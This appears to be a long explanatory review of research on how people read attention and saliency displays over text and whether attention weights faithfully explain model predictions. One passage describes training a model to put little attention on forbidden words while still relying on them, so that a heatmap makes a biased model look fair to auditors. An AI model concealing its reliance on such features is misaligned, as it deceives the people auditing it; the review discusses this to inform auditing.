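When a display enlarges a word in a typed conversation with an AI system, readers are more likely to think the writer stressed the word than to take it for a literally loud one. Few should imagine a loud voice, because nobody is speaking aloud. But readers are used to seeing emphasis in chats, where people type in capitals to shout and chat models often put words in bold.

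Suppose a model writes "I never opened that file" in plain type, and an attention display enlarges "never". An auditor who wants to know whether the model was being evasive might see an insistent denial. An auditor who wants to know which words led to the model's next action has less reason to think about tone, so the hypothesis predicts fewer mistakes. Whether the display misleads could therefore depend on the auditor's task. Testing this prediction would require an experiment with chat logs. Transcripts of voice conversations with an AI system would be closer to the original study, because the person spoke at some volume that the text doesn't show.

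It is already becoming harder to tell who added the emphasis in a chat. Adwankar's *A font that reads what you wrote* describes semfont, a small software library that restyles an AI system's replies as they arrive so that people can skim them. It uses dictionaries and simple rules, not the model's attention weights, to give each word four scores, which set its boldness, colour, slant and highlighting. A word becomes bolder if it is rare in English but frequent in the text. For example, "kubelet", a piece of server software, scores 0.23 when it appears once and 0.51 when it appears three times. A reader of a restyled reply can't see whether the model or the library made a word bold.

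Slant is riskier still. Semfont slants text that sounds uncertain, so in "The build probably failed" the whole sentence can lean a little, and "probably" gets the strongest score. But ordinary prose often uses slanted type for stress, so a reader could mistake a hedge for insistence, nearly the opposite of what the slant means. Adwankar reports no test of how readers interpret the slant.

### Can readers tell which word is larger?

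A reader who knows that size means attention can still misjudge the amount, because two words in the same font size can look quite different. "Happily", for example, is longer than "sour" and has letters that rise above and hang below the others. *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding* (Alexander, Chang and colleagues, 2018) measured how much such differences mislead people.

Alexander and colleagues recruited 301 people online for 12 experiments. Participants saw a word cloud, a loose arrangement of words in different sizes, and had to click on whichever of two darker grey words was in the larger font. The other 40 words were distractors. Users sometimes misinterpret what font size means in such displays, so to rule that out, a tutorial explained the difference between a word's font size and the space it takes up on the screen. The results therefore concern only errors in judging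 size.

In some pairs the word in the larger font was also longer, taller or wider, while in others the word in the smaller font was, which made shape a misleading cue. The table gives the share of correct answers when the fonts differed by about 5 per cent, such as 20 and 21 pixels. The last row comes from a follow-up in which participants had to find the largest word in a cloud containing four others almost as large.

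| What varied besides font size | Shape helps | Shape neutral | Shape misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, English words | 99.2% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Tall letters, random strings | 97.4% | 90.9% | 68.4% |
| Width, same number of letters | 97.5% | not tested | 90.9% |
| Number of letters, same width | 98.2% | not tested | 98.2% |
| Length, finding the largest word | 82.9% | 74.3% | 56.6% |

The two middle experiments, on width and number of letters, show that long words look larger because they are wider. Readers don't seem to be counting letters, since three extra letters made no difference when words had the same width. The wider of two words with the same number of letters did mislead people.

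Tall letters misled participants more than word length did. When both words were the same size, participants picked the one with tall letters 67 per cent of the time, while in a comparable test they picked the longer word 59 per cent of the time. In two further experiments with tall letters, accuracy in the misleading pairs fell to 48 or 49 per cent, no better than chance. These were extreme comparisons between strings full of tall letters and strings with none. Only 870 of the 25,859 English words that Alexander and colleagues checked, about 3 per cent, have no letters that rise above or hang below the rest. But those words include "no", "never" and "error", which matter a good deal to an auditor.

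Alexander and colleagues were surprised by how well people did otherwise. With English words that differed in size by 10 per cent, participants were right 92 per cent of the time even when word length was misleading. At 20 per cent, they were right 97.5 per cent of the time. In the experiment that looked for a ceiling, accuracy stopped improving once the difference reached 20 to 25 per cent. Participants also found the largest word 97 per cent of the time, despite misleading lengths, when it was 15 per cent larger than the four words closest to it in size.

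Given these figures, suppose that readers can reliably tell two sizes apart when the larger is at least 25 per cent bigger, and that a tool spreads its scores evenly over sizes from 12 to 36 points. At the bottom of the scale, readers can tell 12 points from 15, a gap of an eighth of the range of scores. At the top, they can reliably tell a 36-point word only from words smaller than 29 points, a gap of about 30 per cent of the range. The scale therefore separates the highest scores worst, although these are the ones an auditor is most likely to compare.

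The stretched sizes in "the fluffy blue monster" are 12, 36, 21 and 15 points. They all differ by at least 25 per cent, so readers should get the order right. If the weights are nearly even and the scale is fixed from 0 to 1, the sizes run only from 17.8 to 18.2 points, a difference of about 2 per cent. This is smaller than any difference that Alexander and colleagues tested, and the width of "monster" could easily make it seem to have the highest weight.

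Running text may be easier to judge than a word cloud, because neighbouring words stand on the same line and the reader can compare their heights directly. Alexander and colleagues deliberately prevented this comparison in several of their experiments. But their participants had just read a tutorial and had only two marked words to compare, while someone reading a long transcript may have to compare a word with one they saw two pages earlier.

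Alexander and colleagues also tried a remedy, putting each word in a coloured box that was tall enough for any letter and padded at the sides so that its width depended only on the font size. When font sizes differed by 5 per cent, accuracy was then 91 per cent whether word length helped or misled readers. They admit that the result looks worse than an ordinary word cloud. A page of prose would also be harder to read with the boxes.

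### Can readers tell how much larger it is?

In all these tasks, participants judged only which word was larger. A person checking a model will often want to know how much larger it is, since a word with slightly more attention than its neighbours means something different from one with five times as much.

In the monster phrase, "fluffy" has five times the weight of "the" and, on the stretched scale, letters three times as tall, at 36 points against 12. But type grows in width as well as height, so each letter covers nine times the area:

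$$\left(\frac{36}{12}\right)^2 = 9$$

Readers will underestimate the ratio if they go by height and overestimate it if they go by area. Because "fluffy" also has twice as many letters as "the", it would cover 18 times the area if all letters were equally wide.

The error is much larger when the weights are nearly even. The stretched scale still uses the same two sizes, so the letters of "fluffy" cover nine times the area even though the word has about 8 per cent more weight.

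The errors differ with the scale used. According to Georgia Tech's lecture slides on text visualisation (2014), Wordle, a popular tool for making word clouds, sizes words in direct proportion to their frequency, while other tag clouds typically use the square root of the frequency. The table shows both scales applied to a 12-point word and a word with five times its weight.

| Scale | Size of the larger word | Ratio of heights | Ratio of areas, per letter |
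|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proportion | 60 points | 5 | 25 |
| Stretched from 12 to 36 | 36 points | 3 | 9 |
| Square root | 26.8 points | 2.2 | 5 |

Font size should be directly proportional to the attention weight if readers judge a word's height, or to the square root of the weight if they judge its area. The stretched scale is correct for either group only by accident.

Results from Alexander and colleagues suggest that their participants were not simply comparing areas. If all letters are equally wide, a five-letter word at 21 pixels in the first length experiment covers about 69 per cent of the area of an eight-letter word at 20 pixels. At 22 pixels it covers 76 per cent, which is still clearly smaller, yet accuracy in misleading pairs rose from 75 to 91 per cent when the difference in font size went from one pixel to two. People can apparently attend to height when told to. Someone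 who opens an attention display without such a tutorial, wondering how important a word was, might go by the overall impression instead.

*Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* tests this by comparing a display that uses font size with one that uses word area. Participants estimated how quickly word frequencies were rising, and their error was the logarithm of the ratio of the estimated trend to the true one. A perfect estimate scores 0, and an estimate of double or half the true value scores about 0.3 above or below that.

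The same measure works for the monster phrase. On the stretched scale, a reader who judges by height alone sees a ratio of 3 where the true ratio is 5, an error of −0.22. A reader who judges by the area of each letter sees 9, an error of 0.26. With the nearly even weights, those errors become 0.44 and 0.92, so the second reader overestimates the ratio by a factor of about eight. The stretching causes most of the error here, and even a reader with perfect eyesight and a clear legend would make the same mistake.

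Correcting for length as well would make the area of the whole word proportional to its weight, but readers could then misjudge which word has more. "Monster" has a weight of 0.15 and seven letters, while "the" has a weight of 0.10 and three. To make their areas match their weights, the designer would have to print "monster" at about 80 per cent of the size of "the". Anyone who had learned that larger type means more attention would conclude that "the" received more.

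## Are coloured heatmaps over text read more accurately?

A text heatmap keeps every word the same font size and varies only the colour, so "monster" doesn't have to be printed smaller than "the" to make the words' areas match their scores. Word length can still interfere, because a seven-letter word has more than twice as much colour behind it as a three-letter one. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether details like this change how people read the scores. Participants mostly followed the colours, but word length, sentence length and how long they had been doing the task also affected their answers.

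None of the displays enlarged words, so the experiments can't show whether people read colour more accurately than size. They produced 20,250 readings, enough to detect quite small errors.

### Asking how important a word was

In the first study, 50 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read 150 short sentences from reviews, such as "Great Service, Thanks Don". Each word had a background between white and full red, supposedly to show how much the word mattered to a model that classified the review's sentiment. For one randomly chosen word per sentence, participants answered "How important (1-7) do you think the word 'Don' was to the model?" All letters had the same width, so each word's coloured area was proportional to its number of characters. Schuff and colleagues skipped the usual practice round to see whether people's readings changed with experience.

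Schuff and colleagues drew the scores at random, separately for each participant, instead of taking them from a model, so "Don" could be dark red for one person and almost white for another. A real sentiment model would usually give "horrible" a high score. If readers then rated the word as important, they might have been reading the colour, or they might have thought that such a word matters in a review. Random scores separate these two explanations, because "horrible" is as likely to be pale as dark.

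They also produce explanations that look absurd, such as a bright red full stop. Schuff and colleagues accept this because a model's reasoning might not make sense either, and a display has to show that too. But readers who see a lot of nonsense may stop taking the colours seriously. That is a good reason to repeat the test with real scores, which Schuff and colleagues later did.

No rating was strictly right or wrong, because there is no rule for whether a half-saturated red counts as a 4 or a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore looked for factors that changed the ratings when the colour stayed the same.

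### Separating colour from everything else

Several influences can affect a rating at once. Long words tend to be rare words, for example, and some people give high ratings to everything. Schuff and colleagues separated these influences with a statistical model called an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden quantity $z$, the importance that the reader perceives:

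$$z = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{participant}$$

"Additive" means that the model fits a curve for each factor and adds the curves together. The curves can bend, so ratings can rise with word length up to a point and then fall. Extra terms cover pairs of factors, in case word length matters more for pale words than for dark ones. "Mixed" means that the model also gives each participant their own starting level and sensitivity to colour, so that a few generous raters don't distort the curves.

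"Ordinal" refers to how the model turns $z$ into a rating. It estimates the boundaries between ratings from the data instead of assuming they are evenly spaced. In the first study, a rating of 4 covered values of $z$ from 3.29 to 5.15, and a rating of 5 covered 5.15 to 7.10. If a word's colour puts $z$ at 5.0 and its length adds 0.3, the most likely rating changes from 4 to 5, although the score the colour represents is the same.

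People clearly differed in how high their ratings were overall and in how steeply those ratings rose with the colour. Two auditors looking at the same heatmap might therefore give quite different accounts of how much a word mattered. However, this experiment can't rule out that people saw the same thing but used the seven-point scale differently.

### What shifted the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings. Its F statistic, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from noise, was about 729, compared with 4.2 for word length and 4.4 or less for everything else. F doesn't measure how many points a factor adds to a rating, but the curve for colour also covered a much wider range of ratings than any other. Ratings rose with the strength of the red except at the very top of the scale, where a darker shade no longer reliably brought a higher rating.

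Word length had one of the smaller effects. Ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell. The rise fits the idea that readers see more colour as more importance, but Schuff and colleagues have no full explanation for the fall.

Readers gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that a long sentence contains more shades, which makes readers reluctant to call any of them the maximum.

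A word also got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker, even if its own colour was unchanged. One participant gave "Absolutely" a 3 in "Absolutely amazing job!" because it seemed the third darkest of four shades. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because attention weights are shares of a total, and if a tool stretches each text's scores to fill the colour range, comparing words within the text is the only sensible way to read it. But the habit can mislead someone comparing two texts, because the same score can look important in one and minor in the other.

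Ratings rose gradually over the 150 sentences and were still rising at the end. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people start cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases. An auditor who reviews a hundred outputs in one sitting could therefore judge the last ones by a different standard from the first.

Readers also treated very pale words as if they had no colour. One rated a symbol 1 because it had "no color code around it at all", although it had a score like every other word. If a display is meant to show weak influences as well as strong ones, readers would miss some of the weak ones.

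Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a supposed fact-checking model. Colour again had the most influence on ratings (F = 148, against 3.9 for word length). Word length, sentence length and viewing order also affected ratings again, with small differences. Ratings stopped rising about halfway through the session, and they levelled off for words of around 15 characters instead of falling after eight, perhaps because German words are longer. The colours of the other words in the sentence no longer had a detectable effect, but a word's position did.

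Capital letters affected ratings in German but not in English. A word printed entirely in capitals gained 1.9 units of $z$, or roughly one step on the rating scale, which averaged about 1.7 units per step in this study. The estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from almost nothing to more than two steps. Readers may have taken the capitals as emphasis, but words in full capitals are often abbreviations such as "EU", which could seem important to a fact-checker for other reasons. A capital first letter added only about a quarter of a step.

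The last of the three studies used real scores, calculated with integrated gradients. Sixty new participants rated review sentences shown in an ordinary heatmap and two alternatives, giving 3,000 ratings for each display. With the ordinary heatmap, word length and the other words' colours again affected the ratings. This time a word's frequency in the language also had an effect, while sentence length, viewing order and sentiment had no significant effect. Because each display received only 3,000 ratings, this study could have missed effects that the larger first study could detect.

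### When readers answer for themselves

In the first study, strongly positive and negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour. Schuff and colleagues think some readers replaced a hard question (what mattered to the model) with an easier one (what would matter to the reader). Psychologists call this attribute substitution.

One participant described doing almost exactly that. They knew what the red background on a full stop meant, but couldn't see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Others put their own opinion aside. One participant, shown a review consisting only of the word "best", reasoned that a single word ought to be important, but gave it a 2 because the colour was so light.

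Another possible explanation for the higher ratings of emotional words is that readers noticed them more. The brain recordings with large and small type indicated that emotional words attract attention early in reading. The German results are harder to explain that way. Readers rated numbers about 0.8 of a step higher than punctuation marks of the same colour, and time expressions such as "today" about one step higher. Numbers and time expressions are not emotional, but a person checking a fact would look at them.

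On average the effect of sentiment was small, with an F of 1.6. It could still matter in an audit, because the reader's opinion and the display conflict most when the model relies on something irrelevant. If a model rejects loan applications because of a comma and the heatmap colours that comma red, an auditor who assumes the comma can't be important and discounts it would miss the fault that the display was supposed to expose.

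A clearer display may not help a reader who misjudges the amount because of their beliefs rather than poor eyesight or a bad colour scale. Schuff and colleagues expect beliefs to vary more from person to person than visual errors do, and suggest any correction would have to adapt to the individual reader.

### Adjusted colours and bars

Schuff and colleagues tried two ways of removing the visual errors. One was to change the colours in advance so that the errors would cancel out. They took the statistical model from the English study and had it predict how important a word would look in its actual sentence, $p$, and how important a word with the same score would look in a neutral context, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The difference is the predicted bias:

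$$b = p - p_{\text{ref}}$$

If $p$ is 5.3 and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 5.0, for instance, the word looks too important by 0.3, so the program makes it slightly paler. Changing one word's shade alters how its neighbours compare with it, so the program adjusts the sentence word by word and repeats the process up to 100 times, in ever smaller steps. In the examples that Schuff and colleagues published, this removed between 76 and 100 per cent of the bias predicted by their own statistical model. Finding out whether it also removes the bias in people's actual judgements would require a test with new readers.

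The other solution replaced the colours with a bar for each word, drawn in a separate area. All the bars had the same width, so word length did not affect their size, and the top and bottom of the drawing area showed readers where 1 and 0 were. The 60 participants in the study with real scores saw 50 sentences in each format. The table lists the factors that significantly affected their ratings, apart from the score itself.

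| Factor | Ordinary heatmap | Adjusted colours | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | no |
| Sentence length | no | yes | no |
| Viewing order | no | no | yes |
| Rank of the score within the sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Word frequency | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentiment | no | yes | no |
| Capitals | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | no | yes |

On this evidence, adjusting the colours did more harm than good. Viewing order had no significant effect with the ordinary heatmap in this study (p = 0.26), so there was little to correct, though Schuff and colleagues count the flat curve for viewing order after the adjustment as a success. Word length still distorted the ratings, but in a different pattern. Sentence length had no detectable effect with the ordinary heatmap, but with the adjusted colours it had an F of 22, the largest of any factor in the table. The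 adjustment may have caused this effect, because the program darkened words in long sentences to compensate for an error that these readers may not have been making.

The adjusted colours also raised ratings by about 0.7 of a step overall. The choice of neutral context may have contributed. Schuff and colleagues drew 10,001 random combinations of features and used the one with the median prediction, which described a word of nearly 25 letters in a sentence of about four words. They had removed words of 20 letters or more before fitting the model, so this combination was a poor guide to how an ordinary word looks.

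Bars nearly eliminated the effect of word length on ratings, as they were designed to. This also helps explain why length mattered in the heatmap. If people had rated long words higher because long words usually carry more meaning, they should have done the same with bars, where the words were identical. The coloured area is therefore the more likely cause. *In Color Perception, Size Matters* (Stone, 2012) describes how paint looks much more colourful on a wall than on the sample chip. Similarly, a long word might look redder as well as have more red behind it.

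Readers still compared words with each other when scores were shown as bars, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to prevent this. The effect of a score's rank within its sentence was, if anything, clearer with bars (F = 6.6) than with colours (F = 2.1). New effects of viewing order and word position also appeared, but they were weak, and the study tested so many factors that one or both could be due to chance. Readers followed the scores about equally well in both formats (F = 321 for bars, 283 for colours).

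Research on charts has found something similar. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) describes bars as accurate for judging magnitudes but hard to interpret without reference points. The medical experts in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) found bars less helpful than background colour, so accuracy isn't the only consideration.

A display can also show the scores as numbers. *The Effect of Visual and Interactive Representations on Human*, a comparison of ways to show tables of values, recommends considering digits because readers often misjudge colours. But a number over every word would make a long text slow to read.

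The scores can also be described in sentences. In *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022), ten people trained in computational linguistics generally found such descriptions easier to understand than heatmaps. They liked those written by GPT-3.5 best, but in one example the model presented "group" and "growth" as important, although both had some of the lowest scores. Descriptions made by filling in a fixed template avoided this mistake. Newer models would probably make it less often, but a reader who sees only the description can't notice when they do.

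### The colour of the next word

In a text heatmap, the colours around a word affect how people see its colour. Ware (1988), in *Color Sequences for Univariate Maps*, asked ten people to match a small disc in the middle of a coloured map to a key with 16 steps. The surrounding colours shifted their readings away from the true value. For example, the same grey looked darker on a light background. The average error on a grey-to-red scale, which is similar to the white-to-red scale of a text heatmap, was more than three times as large as on a rainbow scale.

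In a later experiment with a real map, surveyors and surveying students did no better than computer science students. Ware concludes that experience with maps is unlikely to help, but the experiment had only 12 participants and could easily have missed a moderate benefit. A rainbow scale would be awkward over text in any case, because readers would need a key to tell whether green means more than blue.

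Words in a sentence are connected by meaning as well as position, so a reader may take "New York" as a unit even if the heatmap gives the two words separate colours. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested how this affects ratings. It used the same question and a similar statistical model, with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking task. Of the 100 participants, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw Shapley scores from a real model.

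They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit in the sentence and occurred together unusually often on Wikipedia. With random scores, the colour of the left-hand word in a phrase affected how important a moderately coloured right-hand word seemed. A dark "New" made a medium-red "York" seem more important, and a pale "New" made it seem less so. Neighbours on either side that did not form a phrase with the word had the opposite effect, so a dark neighbour made the word seem less important. The right-hand word of a phrase had no detectable effect on the left-hand word.

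Jacovi and colleagues explain the difference with a theory from social psychology that people tend to blend the parts of something when they look at it as a whole, and to contrast them when they look at the details. Readers are more likely to look at the whole when the words form a phrase. Ware's purely visual effect could explain the contrast between unrelated words, but not why readers treat "New York" differently from two words that happen to be adjacent.

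The results with Shapley scores complicate this explanation. None of the three effects found with random scores was significant. The only significant influence came from the right-hand word of a phrase, which had shown no effect with random scores. Ratings of pale words shifted towards that word's colour, while ratings of medium-coloured words shifted away from it.

Jacovi and colleagues regard the two experiments as broadly consistent and suggest the results differ because the Shapley scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. Both experiments support the claim that a neighbouring word's colour can affect a rating, but the direction of the effect varies too much for a designer to correct for it.

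### Which effects came back

The Wikipedia experiments also repeated most of the earlier tests. The table compares all five experiments that used ordinary heatmaps. Schuff and colleagues ran the first three, and Jacovi and colleagues ran the last two.

| | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, Shapley scores |
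|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| F for colour | 729 | 148 | 283 | 581 | 19 |
| F for word length | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 16.4 | 4.4 |
| Word length significant | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Viewing order significant | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length significant | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank within the sentence significant | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
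| Capitals significant | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Word length affected ratings in all five experiments (p < 0.0001 in each), and viewing order affected them in four. Designers should take these two effects seriously, but the evidence for effects of sentence length and capitals is much weaker. Jacovi and colleagues write that they reproduced the effect of capitals with both kinds of score, but their figures for the Shapley scores show no such effect (p = 0.71).

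Colour had a much smaller lead in the experiment with Shapley scores, where its F was only about four times that of word length. Unlike random scores, Shapley scores did not use the whole colour range evenly, so readers may have had fewer clear colour differences to go by. The integrated-gradients scores, also from a real model, had this problem to a lesser extent. How closely readers follow a heatmap may therefore depend on how its scores are spread, and results from evenly spread random colours could overstate how accurately people read the heatmaps of some real tools.

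The same five researchers wrote both papers, and no independent group seems to have published a direct replication in 2025 or 2026. All the participants were laypeople rating single words in mostly short sentences. Nobody has shown that auditors reading several pages make the same errors to the same degree.

### What a question about importance can hide

The students who read enlarged words as loud ones made a different kind of mistake, which these experiments were unlikely to detect because participants read in every question that the display was about importance to the model. One participant justified a 7 by pointing out that "you state that the redder the word is, the more influence it has". A reader who thought red meant something else would still have had to answer on a scale of importance.

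A reader might take red to mean that the model treated a word as negative. That would be a reasonable guess in a sentiment task, since many displays use red that way. Asked how important a dark red "horrible" was to the model, this reader would probably answer 7, as would someone who understood the colour. The statistical model would count both readings as accurate. To tell the two readers apart, a study would have to ask a question they would answer differently, such as whether the model treated the word as positive or negative.

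Schuff and colleagues did let participants comment, and one comment they quote comes close to showing a misread property. In a sentence ending "took care of it", a participant noticed that the spaces between the words had no colour and concluded that the "AI is judging 'it' by itself", separately from the phrase. The spaces were white because the designers had coloured only the words. The participant mistook a feature of the layout for a fact about how the model processes language, and this mistake can't be detected from their rating of 7.

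People seem to make such inferences more freely when researchers ask open questions. In interviews for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants drew conclusions from feature-importance displays that went beyond what the displays contained. A second explanation that answered their question did not reliably change how they understood the first.

Comparing the heatmap evidence with the comments about loudness therefore doesn't show that colour is the safer choice. Colour may be less likely than size to suggest volume, but it has its own associations. *SpeechCap*, the captioning system for virtual reality, uses colour for emotion, and a reader looking for anger in a transcript could easily mistake a red word for an angry one.

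An experiment could test this with a typed conversation in which a model writes "I never opened that file" and the display colours "never" dark red. The researcher could ask how firmly the model denied opening the file, because only readers who mistake the colour for insistence have a reason to change their answer when the colour is removed. Asking how important "never" was to the model would not separate these readers from those who take the colour for attention, since both groups will give a high rating.

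## If the display is read correctly, what does it say about the model?

Suppose an auditor makes none of the mistakes described so far. Looking at a heatmap of a film review, they know that the colour stands for attention and correctly see that "waste" has the strongest shade. The model has classified the review as negative. The auditor can conclude that it did so because of "waste" only if the attention weights faithfully reflect what the model relied on.

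Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The answer depends on the type of model and the task. In large models, it also depends on how a tool combines thousands of weights into one score per word.

### Different weights, same prediction

The review with "waste" comes from Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which started the argument. They mainly studied BiLSTMs, an older type of network that processes text in both directions, with a single attention step that gives each word one weight. Their tasks included classifying reviews and hospital records, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and moving the weight to different words should change the prediction.

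"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, attention and gradients had an average tau of 0.37. Ignoring ties, they put about 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. On posts about baseball and hockey, tau was only about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

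Neither alternative is a perfect standard, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and the many irrelevant words in a text add noise to any ranking. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because tau on the IMDb reviews rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately. Tau was probably lower with the BiLSTM because its vector for each word also carries information about the surrounding words.

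They then changed the weights of the trained network and left everything else alone. The network had given the "waste" review a score of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the score by no more than 0.01. For this review, the weights they found shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the score was still 0.01.

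This is possible because the last step of the network amounts to averaging one number per word:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\, s_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the attention weight and $s_i$ is the evidence in the vector at word $i$. A score of −4.6 corresponds to an output of 0.01. Suppose the vector at "waste" has $s = -4.6$, and the BiLSTM has carried enough of the review's sentiment into the vector at "was" that it has $s = -4.6$ too. The weight can then move from one word to the other without changing the output. If it moves to "was", a heatmap would colour that word, although the evidence came from its neighbours.

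One exception was the task of identifying patients with diabetes from their hospital records. Changing the weights there did change the prediction, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis. In most of the other tasks, many different heatmaps fitted the same prediction. That is a good reason not to treat the darkest word as the cause, but it doesn't show that the weights the network actually used were meaningless.

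### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and their weights only have to produce one score. If that score is fixed and the weights must sum to one, 177 of them can still vary within limits. It would be surprising if no alternative existed, and finding one doesn't show that a network could learn to produce it.

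Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the same kind of BiLSTM. In one, they trained the network with equal weights for all words to see whether it needed attention. On two news-related tasks it lost less than one point of accuracy on a 100-point scale, and they dropped those tasks from the rest of the study because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This reasoning is sensible for choosing test cases, but an auditor can't apply it so easily, because a network may rely on weights that it could have learned to do without.

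They also trained the network eight times from different random starting values. The weights hardly changed for short sentences from film reviews but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less remarkable than they look.

For the third test, they built a simple model that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using weights taken from elsewhere. If the BiLSTM's weights mark informative words, they should help this model too. For the last test, a stricter version of the search for alternatives, they trained a complete second network, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

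| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
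| Simple model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It did much worse with the adversary's weights on every dataset except anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention learns something real about which words matter.

A sensible heatmap is evidence about the task more than about the network. On IMDb, the adversary's attention was almost as far from the original network's as the distance measure allows (0.615 out of 0.693), yet the adversary scored 0.905, slightly better than the original. So two networks can classify reviews equally well even if one has a sensible heatmap and the other a useless one. An auditor who receives only one of them can't tell from its accuracy which kind it is. A sensible heatmap shows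 that the coloured words are informative about reviews in general, which the auditor probably already knew.

A developer could even exploit this to hide which words a model relies on. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, describes a way to train a model to put little attention on a set of forbidden words while still demonstrably relying on them. If those words revealed a job applicant's sex, a heatmap would make the model look fair.

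Much of the disagreement is about what people want from an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that the findings against attention don't rule out plausible explanations. A plausible explanation may be enough for someone summarizing a review, but an auditor needs a faithful one, because the two differ when a model relies on the wrong thing.

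### One text or two

In most of these experiments, the network classified a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that this explained the contradictory findings, so they repeated the tests on translation and on tasks with two texts. They either trained the network with equal attention weights from the start or shuffled the learned attention weights after training. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for translation, where the score (BLEU) measures overlap with a human translation.

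| Task | Normal attention | Trained with equal weights | Weights shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| IMDb reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | 66.2 | 58.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| The same, more varied texts (MultiNLI) | 61.1 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| Questions needing one fact (bAbI) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 28.3 |
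| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects a model's reasoning in tasks with two texts but not in tasks with one. They argue that with a single text, attention works only as a gate that lets some words through more than others, and the rest of the network can largely make up for its absence. With two texts, the attention weights on one text depend on the other.

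The size of the drop in accuracy when all words get equal weight is less informative than it seems. In these two-text networks, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of the first text's words, and the second text affects the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore removes the second text's influence completely. SNLI and MultiNLI have three possible answers, and accuracy fell to about a third, which is what a network would get by guessing. Attention is indispensable here because of how the network is wired, but that doesn't imply that the word with the second-highest weight mattered more than the word with the fifth-highest.

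When Vashishth and colleagues removed the word with the highest attention weight from a two-text or translation task, the output generally changed considerably more than when they removed a random word. But in Jain and Wallace's earlier study, rankings of all the words by attention and by gradients agreed no better on two-text tasks than on reviews, with a tau between 0.17 and 0.42. Both findings can be true if attention identifies the top word fairly well but ranks the others badly. In that case, an auditor could put some trust in the largest word in a display but should read little into the size differences among the rest.

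*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) adds a little support for separating the tasks. In its experiments, the adversarial training from Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, which had worked on classification, did not produce different weights for question answering or sentence pairs.

People can't tell the two kinds of task apart by looking at the words. Vashishth and colleagues showed annotators 200 examples per task, half with the original weights and half with shuffled ones, and asked whether the three highest-weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDb reviews, the annotators judged the words relevant in 84 per cent of the original examples and irrelevant in 88 per cent of the shuffled ones. Yet shuffling reduced the network's accuracy on the reviews from 91 to 84 per cent, while its accuracy on the bAbI questions fell from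 98 to 24 per cent. The original top words had looked convincing in both tasks, although accuracy on IMDb depended little on the weights.

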